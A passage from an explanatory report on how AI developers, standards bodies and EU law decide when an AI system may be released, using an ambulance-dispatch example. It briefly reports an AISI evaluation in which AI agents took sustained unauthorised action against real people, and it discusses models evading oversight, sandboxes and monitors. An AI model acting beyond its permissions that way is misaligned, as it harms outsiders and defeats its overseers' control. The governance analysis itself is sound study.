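One reply is that the bias comes from wanting to release the product, and that this desire affects an organisation whatever paperwork it uses. A written argument at least gives a critic something specific to attack, but this only helps if the critic has the time and expertise to read it.

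Another reply is to make the search for contrary evidence part of the case. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on the assurance of critical software, proposed this in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The team lists "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and must address each one. The third column of the table is a simple version of this. However, the same team chooses which doubts to write down and can choose ones it knows how to answer.

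Under OpenAI's guidelines, someone from another team writes a dissenting report on each safety case, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The dissenter looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. This answers Leveson better than the other two replies do, because the dissenter succeeds by finding something wrong. However, the dissenter still works for the company that wants to continue, and the training team could respond without changing anything. A developer could also start by doing what Leveson recommends, then build its safety case around the hazards it has found.

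### Who makes the decision?

People still have to decide whether the evidence justifies a release. Usually, those who know the evidence best make a recommendation, someone with more authority decides, and a named risk owner accepts the residual risk. At the ambulance service, the head of clinical safety could make the recommendation and the director could decide and accept the risk, but the patients, who would suffer most from a mistake, would have no part in the process.

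Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, its Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to leadership and a board committee, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025). Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, high-risk cases went up to its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, explains more fully how the company accepts risk. Google first tests a model against its capability thresholds. If the model reaches none of them, Google deems the risk acceptable. If it reaches one, staff develop safeguards and estimate the residual risk, and for the more serious thresholds they must also write a safety case. The "appropriate governance function" then decides whether the risk is acceptable.

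Google does not identify this function, whereas its 2025 policy gave three councils as examples of who might approve a response plan. Google also does not quantify acceptable risk. Reviewers consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, how often similar harm has occurred, and whether other companies' public models already have the same capability with weaker safeguards. Google admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective and describes the aim as "balancing safety with innovation". Two careful reviewers could follow this process with the same evidence and reach opposite decisions, and an outsider could not show that either had broken the rules.

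OpenAI's September guidelines are more specific about who decides, although they cover training rather than release. They apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the safety case, and any of them can veto the training run.

Reviewers are more likely to stop a run with a flawed safety case if any one of them can veto it than if they need a majority. Suppose the safety case has a fatal flaw, and each of three reviewers has an even chance of spotting it. If they judge independently, at least one will veto the run seven times out of eight, while a majority will vote to stop it half the time. The real advantage is smaller because reviewers read the same document and talk to each other. Vetoes also stop more runs that would have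 been fine.

凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety guidelines for frontier AI training make the senior leaders in charge of a training run accountable for its safety case and for any incident response, including in their performance reviews. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. This is a sensible default because someone must then act for the run to continue. OpenAI paused training of its latest model around the time it published the guidelines. It was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them.

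A veto or a dissenting report works only if people feel able to use it. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, including a former co-leader of its safety-case programme, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI's handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They acknowledge that other accounts of the episode are circulating. If they are right about the fear, a dissenting report could become a formality within weeks, even if the written procedure stayed the same.

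### Approving part of a release

A developer can restrict a release instead of choosing between full release and none. Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. It gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and said it would use what it learned to guide later releases. Anthropic (2026) then released its next model of this kind in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

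In a staged release, the developer uses evidence from each group of users to decide whether to admit a larger one. The rule of three can help decide how much larger. By this rule, after 10,000 uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, so if the next stage has 100,000 uses, the developer should be prepared for up to about 30 failures. Thirty cases of bad medical billing advice may be acceptable. But even one case of help with a biological weapon could be too many, and a longer first stage would not make the evidence strong enough.

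The first users may also differ from later ones. Partners chosen for their trustworthiness won't try to misuse the model, so a first stage without incidents is good evidence about accidents but poor evidence about misuse. Google allows a release to a small number of trusted testers without its usual capability assessment if the governance function accepts the residual risk. That approval relies on the testers being trustworthy, so it shouldn't carry over when the developer opens access to everyone.

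A partial approval should also state when it will be withdrawn. The ambulance service decided before launch that a third delayed call within a year would stop the tool. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* goes further and argues for recurrent authorisation, in which permission to run a model has to be renewed. It treats tests before release as necessary, but would base control mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and incident handling. Renewal requires the developer to produce fresh evidence to keep running the model, whereas an open-ended approval continues until someone else produces evidence for stopping it.

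### When the model is already in use

Serious harm from a frontier model is often possible before public release, so a check only at that point may come too late. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist. Staff may also let the model work as an agent on the company's own code and computers, where a mistake or a deliberate attempt to evade oversight could do more damage than in a customer's chat window.

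Tests meant to find dangers before the public encounters them can themselves cause harm. In July 2026, AISI was running a routine hacking evaluation with access to the open internet and some of the models' safety filters switched off. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

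Google's framework applies different conditions at different stages. Once a model reaches a threshold, its weights need adequate security at every stage. The review of residual risk is narrower:

| Threshold the model has reached | Public release | Internal use | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as help with weapons or hacking | Review required | No review required | No review required |
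| AI research ability, or ability to evade oversight | Review required | Review required if the use is high-risk | No review required |

The top row is defensible if employees are the only users, and Google judges that background checks and access restrictions deal with the risk of an employee misusing a model. The bottom row covers the risk of a model acting against instructions, which background checks on staff do not address. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers internal deployment only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

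Some models may never be released to the public. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) recounts that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes a model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and is for internal use only. A condition that applied only at public release would never apply to that model, however much of the company's work it did.

Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period for alignment tests before staff could use Mythos Preview in tools that let it act as an agent, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's published assessment of the model. A day is enough for automated tests but too short for a human study or much red-teaming, and automated tests are the kind a model may recognise as tests.

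OpenAI's training guidelines call for a safety case even earlier, before a reinforcement learning run starts or continues. It has to cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how well the sandbox (the sealed-off computing environment the model runs in) contains the model, and whether monitors would notice a problem. OpenAI also wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers for another model, so that it can undo the effects. Otherwise, a misaligned model could influence later models even if the company never released it.

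OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out different protections for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against large-scale misuse once the public has access. At the first stage, nobody has yet seen how the new model behaves, so the developer has to rely mostly on evidence about the sandbox.

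## What do risk-management standards require an organisation to do?

A developer that sets its own limits and judges its own evidence can also decide how carefully to do both. A standard reduces that discretion by specifying steps that anyone claiming to follow it must take. Most organisations adopt standards voluntarily, but customers can require them by contract and governments can give them legal weight.

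The best-known AI standard is a management system standard, which specifies how an organisation runs a process, not how safe its product must be. Medical device makers use a standard that covers the product and requires them to judge its risk before release. The European Union has asked for standards of both types for its AI Act.

### Managing the organisation

Suppose the company that supplies the ambulance service's tool wants to follow ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the IEC published in December 2023 for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. The company first decides which parts of its business the management system will cover. Its leaders adopt an AI policy, set objectives and give named people responsibility for meeting them. Staff assess the risks and plan safeguards, and a manager approves the plan and accepts the risk that remains. Staff also assess how the tool could affect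 individuals, groups and society. The company must then audit itself at intervals, have top management review the results, and correct whatever went wrong.

Each step leaves a document.

| Document | What the supplier might write in it |
|---|---|
| Scope | The dispatch tool and the team that builds it, but not the company's chatbot |
| AI policy | The company will not sell a tool that makes emergency care slower |
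| Risk assessment | The tool may rank a cardiac arrest too low; the causes, likelihood and consequences |
| Treatment plan | Calls about unconscious patients go straight to the top; the head of product accepts the remaining risk |
| Statement of applicability | Which of the standard's 38 listed controls the company uses, and why it leaves out the others |
| Impact assessment | Effects on callers, including those who speak a second language, and on dispatchers |
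| Audit and review records | Staff skipped two tests in March; what the company changed and who checked it |

One of the 38 controls requires the company to write a deployment plan and ensure that "appropriate requirements" are met before deployment. This could work as a release condition, but the company decides what is appropriate. The company could require the tool to misplace fewer than one cardiac arrest in 1,000, or only that the installers have finished their training. It could even leave the control out if it justified doing so.

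### What happens in a certification audit

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. A company hires a certification body, such as BSI in Britain, and a national accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds rules for auditors of AI management systems, including what they need to know about AI.

In the first stage of an audit, the auditors read the documents and decide whether the company is ready. They might find that the scope is vague, or that the company has not yet audited itself. In the second stage, they look for evidence that staff do what the documents describe. They interview people, watch them work and follow a sample of projects through the records. For the dispatch tool, an auditor might pick an update from June, ask for its risk assessment and test results, and ask the manager who approved it what they had looked at.

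The auditors report any failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. A missing signature would probably be minor, and the company could get its certificate by presenting a plan to fix it. If the company had not assessed the risks of any of its products, the nonconformity would be major, and the company would have to correct it before getting the certificate. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year.

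Auditors who check only a sample of projects can miss a lot. If the company skipped the risk assessment on 3 of its 40 projects and the auditors choose 6 at random, there is about a 61% chance that they see none of the three. Good auditors improve their odds of finding such projects by choosing ones that look risky.

Auditors also work largely from the supplier's own criteria. Suppose the test report shows 12 misplaced cardiac arrests in 1,000. Releasing the tool is a nonconformity if the supplier's rule allows one, but it conforms if the rule allows 20. An auditor can ask how the supplier arrived at 20, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains no figure to compare it with. Auditors do not normally run the tool on recorded calls themselves.

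The certificate lists the company's name, the standard, the activities and sites within its scope, and the dates. It means the certification body judged that the company's management system conforms to the standard. It does not certify that any product is safe or show how much residual risk the company has accepted. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified to ISO/IEC 42001, but such certification is not an assessment of any particular Claude model. A buyer should read the scope first, because a company with ten AI products may have had only one of them audited.

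### Guidance without a certificate

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts ISO 31000 to AI. It contains recommendations, not requirements, so organisations cannot be certified against it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it recommends that an organisation decide in advance how to measure consequences and likelihood, and how to treat several risks that occur together or in sequence. For example, the ambulance service might be able to tolerate a garbled transcript or a night with half the usual staff, but the two together could be dangerous. ISO/IEC 23894 also recommends reviewing public information about comparable systems, so the supplier would find out what had gone wrong with dispatch tools in other cities.

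ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) explains how to do the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires but describes only briefly. The organisation records what the system is for, how people might misuse it, what data it relies on, where it will run and whom it could affect, then lists the likely benefits and harms. The assessment has no pass mark. It is useful because the organisation has to write down effects on people whom an analysis of the supplier's business risks might miss, such as a caller with a strong accent.

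The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. It has four functions:

- **Govern:** assign responsibility, adopt policies and train staff.
- **Map:** establish what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm.
- **Measure:** test the system and track its risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to treat, act on them and respond to incidents.

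NIST divides these into 72 more specific outcomes. One outcome under "manage" is a decision on whether development or deployment should go ahead. NIST also advises organisations to stop both safely when a risk is unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already happening or a catastrophe is possible. This advice on stopping is plainer than any in ISO/IEC 42001. But NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, and nobody checks whether it has followed the advice.

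NIST's generative AI profile (2024) applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It names 12 risks, from help with chemical and biological weapons to confident false statements, and suggests more than 200 actions. A developer can act on a named risk more easily than on an instruction to be comprehensive. However, governments can disagree about which risks to list. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

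### Medical devices: a judgement before release

ISO 14971 (2019) covers risk management for medical devices. Like Guide 51, it defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. It requires the manufacturer to write a plan for each device that includes criteria for acceptable risk, and to keep the evidence in a risk management file.

Suppose the maker of an insulin pump decides to accept no more than one serious overdose per million days of use. After adding an alarm and capping the dose, it still estimates three per million days. It has to look for further safeguards. If none is practicable, it may gather evidence on whether the medical benefit outweighs the remaining risk. Diabetes is dangerous without insulin, so the benefit might outweigh the risk. If the evidence does not support that conclusion, the risk stays unacceptable unless the maker changes the pump or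 narrows its intended use.

The maker must also judge the overall residual risk from all the hazards combined. Before commercial release, it checks whether staff have carried out the plan, whether the overall residual risk is acceptable, and whether it has a way to collect information once patients are using the pump.

ISO 14971 requires a judgement about each product before release, whereas a company can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without making one. But ISO 14971 does not set acceptable levels of risk either. The pump's maker chose the figure of one in a million, and it can still release a pump that misses that figure if it judges that the medical benefit outweighs the risk. This is tolerable in medicine because regulators, or bodies acting for them, can read the file for many devices and reject the maker's reasoning.

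According to Ziosi and colleagues, ISO 14971 also allows a manufacturer to reuse the analysis of a similar device, but only after systematically assessing how the differences between the devices could affect the risk. AI developers make similar comparisons. Under their policies in 2025, Meta used comparable models to choose which tests to run, and Anthropic used a model's improvement over earlier ones to decide whether the model needed a full assessment. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether either company examined the differences in the way ISO 14971 requires.

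### The European standards

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a risk management system. European Parliament Research (*AI Act*, 2025) expects the Act to take full effect in 2028. The Act lists setting priorities for emergency dispatch as a high-risk use, so it would cover the ambulance tool.

The European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that would help companies comply with the legislation. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that it reviews a finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that relies on the standard is then legally presumed to comply. The wording a standards committee chooses therefore has much more influence than ordinary guidance.

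#### EN 18286: quality management

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the standards to appear. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it sets out a way to meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

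The October 2025 draft in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) uses "quality" to mean compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, so satisfying customers is not enough. The draft has clauses on data, testing, suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents, and an annex on consulting people whose fundamental rights the system might affect. It also counts a system as put into service if a company builds and deploys it for its own use, so a company would not avoid the requirements just by not selling the system.

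Another annex matches the clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001. A company that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could reuse much of its paperwork, but the certificate alone does not give it the legal presumption. According to adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, an outside body assessing a quality system under the Act examines the documents for every part of Article 17, checks the procedures for keeping the system effective, and reviews proposed changes. The body continues its surveillance after approval.

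#### prEN 18228: risk management

The draft standard prEN 18228 ("pr" marks a proposal) matters more for release. According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), it covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not risks that organisations themselves face. Damage to property, the environment or infrastructure counts when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

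Like ISO 14971, the draft requires a risk management file, an order of preference for safeguards, and an evaluation of the overall residual risk. A system conforms only if its overall residual risk is acceptable both for its intended purpose and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, whether deliberate or not. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify acceptable levels.

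Fundamental rights make those criteria harder to write. Suppose the ambulance tool handles cardiac-arrest calls from 800 first-language speakers and 200 second-language speakers each year, and delays 0.1% of the first group's calls and 0.5% of the second group's. The total is 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 delayed calls, which is within the service's limit of two, yet second-language speakers are five times as likely to wait. A limit on the total would not reveal this difference, so the provider would need a separate criterion for it and would have to decide how large a difference to allow, which is partly a legal question. The draft has an annex that covers setting criteria for interference with rights and how the protection of rights varies.

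The phrase "state of the art" also causes difficulty. Providers have to take the state of the art into account when they decide whether a system is suitable for the market. The draft defines it as generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. This definition is fair to a small company selling software for sorting job applications. But for a new kind of AI system, good practice may not exist yet, or may be whatever the leading companies happen to do.

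#### Where the draft stands

The public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments, opened on 7 May 2026. The Finnish body, SFS (2026), took comments until 9 July. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a comment period of 11 September to 11 November for the German and English version. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, forecasts publication on 30 March 2027. Until the standard is published, companies have only a draft, which carries no legal presumption.

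CEN and CENELEC had hoped to finish by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the exceptional measures they adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the work would complete six of the most delayed drafts. If an enquiry went well, the organisations could skip the final formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. (EN 18286 still had a formal vote, which closed in June 2026.)

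Speed helps companies, which need to know how to comply before the law applies to them. But if a commenter found a serious gap in a draft that took the shorter route, companies could rely on a first version that still had the gap. CEN and CENELEC say that the working groups will see each draft and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), from 27 November, called on the Commission to make the process more transparent.

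### The standards compared

| Standard or framework | Whose risk? | Can a company get a certificate? | Does it set a limit? | Can it hold back a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's, including effects on people and society | Yes | No, the company sets criteria | Only if the company's own rules do |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Mainly the organisation's | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | People's and society's | No | No | No, but it can inform the decision |
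| NIST framework | People's, organisations' and the environment's | No | No | It advises stopping, but nobody enforces this |
| ISO 14971 | Patients' and other people's | Usually as part of a wider quality audit | No, the manufacturer sets criteria | Yes, if the manufacturer judges the residual risk unacceptable |
| EN 18286 | The public's, through the AI Act | Outside bodies can assess a company against it | No | Indirectly, because a system must comply with the Act when it reaches the market |
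| prEN 18228 | People's health, safety and rights | Not while it is a draft | No, the provider sets criteria | Yes, for a provider that wants to conform |

The fourth column has the same answer in every row. The ambulance service could not have learned from any of these documents that two delayed calls a year was the right limit, or that 20 was too many.

### Why general-purpose models are a bad fit

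Most risk standards start from what a product is for. An insulin pump delivers insulin, so its maker can list the ways a nurse might set it wrongly. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no single setting of use to assess, and that it is unclear how its developer should define the scope and context. If the model's intended purpose is to answer whatever people ask, almost any misuse is foreseeable, and the developer cannot list them all.

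A developer can partly solve this problem. It knows how its own staff use a model, so it can define the context for internal deployment quite precisely. It can also learn something about outside use from contracts and monitoring, though monitoring provides this information only after release.

Responsibility also gets split between companies. If the dispatch tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, the tool's supplier knows about ambulances but may be unable to examine the model, and the developer who can examine it may never have heard of the tool. Each could analyse its own part competently without anyone testing what happens when a routine model update changes how the tool interprets a phrase like "he's gone a funny colour". EN 18286 has a clause on the supply chain, but a small supplier may not have the bargaining power to get the information it needs.

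Standards and audits can lag behind changes in AI models. ISO reviews its standards every five years, so ISO/IEC 42001 need not come up for review until 2028, and a developer can replace its model several times between two annual audits. Ziosi and colleagues note that the AI risk standards date from before general-purpose AI became prominent, and that developers' policies already include some useful practices the standards mostly lack. Microsoft's policy, for example, used a quick check for early signs of a dangerous capability to decide when a model needed deeper testing. Several policies also provided for testing by outside experts, which risk standards rarely mention.

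The standards require top management to take responsibility and provide enough staff and money, which most developers' policies left vague or did not mention. Guide 51 requires an organisation to evaluate a risk both before and after adding safeguards, so choosing a safeguard does not settle whether to release the product. Ziosi and colleagues found that Microsoft's policy separates these two decisions but most others do not. They recommend combining the standards' approach with the developers'. A new standard could do so by keeping the requirements on responsibility and records while letting developers update the list of tests more often.

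### Why specify the process at all?

People who disagree about how many deaths are acceptable can still agree that a company should write down its limit before testing, name the person who accepts the residual risk and keep the results. A standard for every kind of AI could hardly set the limit itself, because a limit of two delayed cardiac arrests a year would be irrelevant to a company selling recruitment software, and a figure that suited this year's models might be far too strict or too lax for the next ones.

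Written criteria also make it possible to compare organisations. Suppose five suppliers of dispatch tools set limits of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 40 delayed calls a year for cities of the same size. Anyone who saw all five files could ask the fifth supplier to justify its limit, but companies usually keep such files confidential.

The objection is that the fifth supplier could still follow every step. Its limit is objective, because anyone can count the delayed patients. It could test carefully, document everything and release a tool that delays 39 patients a year, just under its limit of 40. Requiring a process catches companies that never thought about the risk or that break their own rules, but it does little about a company that has thought about the risk and decided to accept too much of it.

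This is a good reason to use process standards alongside limits, not instead of them. The ambulance service can set the missing number itself by writing its limit of two delayed calls into the purchase contract. The supplier then has a definite limit to meet, and the service can refuse to pay if the supplier fails to meet it. People who might be harmed by someone using a frontier model have no contract with its developer, so they can't set the number that way.

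## What does the law require before release?

People who have no contract with an AI developer depend on legislators to set conditions on their behalf. Before a company releases a product, a law may require it to publish a document, follow a process or get permission. These requirements overlap, since a company that needs permission usually also has to follow a process and file many documents.

Drugs are the best-known example of a product that needs permission before release. In the United States, a company must submit its plans to the FDA before testing a new drug on people, and it cannot sell the drug until the FDA has reviewed the results and approved it. Aircraft makers need a type certificate from the FAA, which they get by showing through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets the airworthiness rules. The FAA lets some of the manufacturer's own employees do much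 of the checking on its behalf, which makes the approval less independent.

One way to compare laws is by whether they let a company release a system it judges dangerous once it has published everything required. A drug company could not do the equivalent, because it needs the FDA's approval however much it publishes.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's risk management rules for high-risk systems mainly require a process. They apply to the provider, which is usually the company that develops the system. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the current text, and the table applies the rules to the ambulance service's dispatch tool.

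| Paragraph | What the provider has to do | Example for the dispatch tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set up a risk management system, document it and maintain it | The supplier keeps one file for the tool and updates it |
| 2 | Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights; assess them in intended use and foreseeable misuse; add what monitoring reveals; adopt safeguards | The tool ranks a cardiac arrest too low, or dispatchers stop reading low-ranked calls |
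| 3 | Cover only risks it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information | A misranked call counts, but a shortage of ambulances does not |
| 4 | Consider how the Act's requirements affect one another | Explaining each ranking helps dispatchers check it but takes time to read |
| 5 | Make the remaining risk acceptable, for each hazard and overall, using design first, then other safeguards, then information and training | Any unclear answer about breathing sends the call to the top |
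| 6–8 | Test before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen beforehand; some tests may take place in real conditions | The tool delays at most 0.2% of cardiac-arrest calls, at 95% confidence |
| 9 | Consider effects on people under 18 and other vulnerable groups | A child makes the call |
| 10 | Combine this work, if it wishes, with risk management under other EU laws | One process also covers the medical device rules, if they apply |

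Foreseeable misuse doesn't have to be malicious. The supplier did not intend dispatchers to stop reading low-ranked calls, but anyone who has worked a busy night shift could predict that they would, so it belongs in the analysis.

Paragraph 8 legally requires the limit to be set before testing, which the ambulance service did voluntarily. If the service's second test had found five misplaced calls, the estimate would have been within the limit but the upper figure would not. With a threshold that included a confidence level, the service would have known what to do in that case.

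Paragraph 3 is harder to defend. Read literally, it leaves out any serious risk that nobody knows how to reduce, and such a risk might be the best reason not to release the system at all. It also means that a software supplier does not have to answer for a city's shortage of ambulances, which is fair.

Paragraph 5 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" without specifying who judges. In practice, the provider judges first. A provider that considers its own tool too dangerous cannot lawfully sell it in the EU, however much it discloses. But a provider could judge 40 delayed calls a year acceptable, and the Act sets no numerical limit that would rule this out.

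### Conformity assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets Article 9 and the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. For most stand-alone uses on the Act's high-risk list, including emergency dispatch, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

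Outside bodies have a limited role. Among the listed stand-alone uses, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, mentions only biometric systems, such as face recognition, as a category for which such bodies need designation. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through the product's own assessment procedure. That procedure often involves an outside body, but under the regulation, adding high-risk AI does not automatically require one. Where the law requires outside assessment of a system that the EU's AI Office supervises, the European Commission is responsible for assessing it before sale. This is the closest the Act comes to the FDA's role, but it covers few systems.

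The authorities mostly check everything else after release. National regulators can ask for the supplier's file, order changes or take the system off the market, but they may not look at it until someone complains.

### Why the dates moved

None of these high-risk rules apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026:

| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as recruitment or emergency dispatch | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
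| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The main reason was that the technical standards were late. According to the law firm Cooley, companies would have had to show that they complied without finished benchmarks. Many governments were late too. The Act required each member state to name a single contact point for market surveillance by August 2025, but *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that only eight had told the Commission of one by March 2026.

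The Commission had proposed tying the start date to whether the standards and other support were ready. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final law uses fixed dates instead. Fixed dates help companies plan but leave little room for further delays. If the risk management standard appears in March 2027, as forecast, suppliers of stand-alone systems will have about eight months to apply it.

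Systems already on the market get more time. If the supplier lawfully installs its tool in one city in November 2027, it can sell identical copies to other cities in 2029 without meeting Article 9. A significant change to the design ends this exemption, so a supplier that keeps improving its product could lose it quickly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That deadline would apply to a tool used by a public ambulance service.

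### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the EU did not postpone these. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do this.

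*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the detail in its chapter on safety and security. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that developers can use to demonstrate compliance. It has less legal force than a harmonised standard, because following it does not create a presumption that the developer has obeyed the law.

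#### The framework and acceptance criteria

A developer that signs this chapter first writes a framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It must have the framework in place at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and it gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. In the framework, the developer must specify when it will run lighter tests during development, who is responsible for each part of the work, and when it expects to build a model that reaches the next level of risk.

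The list always includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer defines measurable "tiers" based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It also explains why the way it uses the tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, gives a sample tier for hacking. A model reaches this tier if it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the developer would need strong protection against theft of the weights. Before releasing it, the developer would also need to verify the identity of people who want its advanced hacking abilities and monitor for criminal use. METR cautions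 that these safeguards may not be enough, and the Code does not prescribe them.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to explain how it follows the Code, but the framework sets no capability levels for harmful manipulation. The Code allows other criteria for some risks, but not for the four that are always on its list, including this one. It is therefore hard to see how the framework meets the Code's requirement for tiers.

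Developers choose how much risk to accept, and the Code lets them update their frameworks, even at the last minute. They have to record what changed and why, which makes a convenient change easier to spot. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is therefore only partly right to argue that setting the criteria in advance stops developers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

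#### The safety margin

The developer must apply its criteria with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, for tests that fail to draw out everything it can do, and for people bypassing the safeguards. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

Suppose a model can solve hacking challenges that take an expert five hours, and better tools could double that time before the next assessment. The model could then solve ten-hour challenges, which would put it past METR's sample tier of eight hours. A developer with an adequate margin would treat the model as having already reached that tier.

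The Code also allows rough estimates of risk, such as "moderate" or "critical", or a position on a risk matrix. Matrices can rank risks badly, so a developer could follow the Code and still have a poor idea of how close it is to its risk limit.

#### The report, and what happens if the risk is unacceptable

Signatories may proceed with development, release or use only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. Depending on the case, they may also have to withhold, restrict access to, withdraw or recall the model.

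If the developer decides to release the model, it sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report describes the safety margins and lists foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. It also contains the test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the AI Office can see more than a summary score.

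The report is due by the day of release, so the AI Office may have no time to read it beforehand. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as the developer promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The public gets only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

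Under the Code, a signatory may not release a model whose risk it judges unacceptable. But the signatory makes that judgement using criteria it wrote, and the Code does not require anyone else to agree before release.

#### Who signed

By August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show its compliance in some other way.

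### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can evaluate a model before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but the developer doesn't have to wait for it to do so. The unit responsible for evaluations had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

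The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, most of which were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. A false or incomplete answer can itself lead to a fine.

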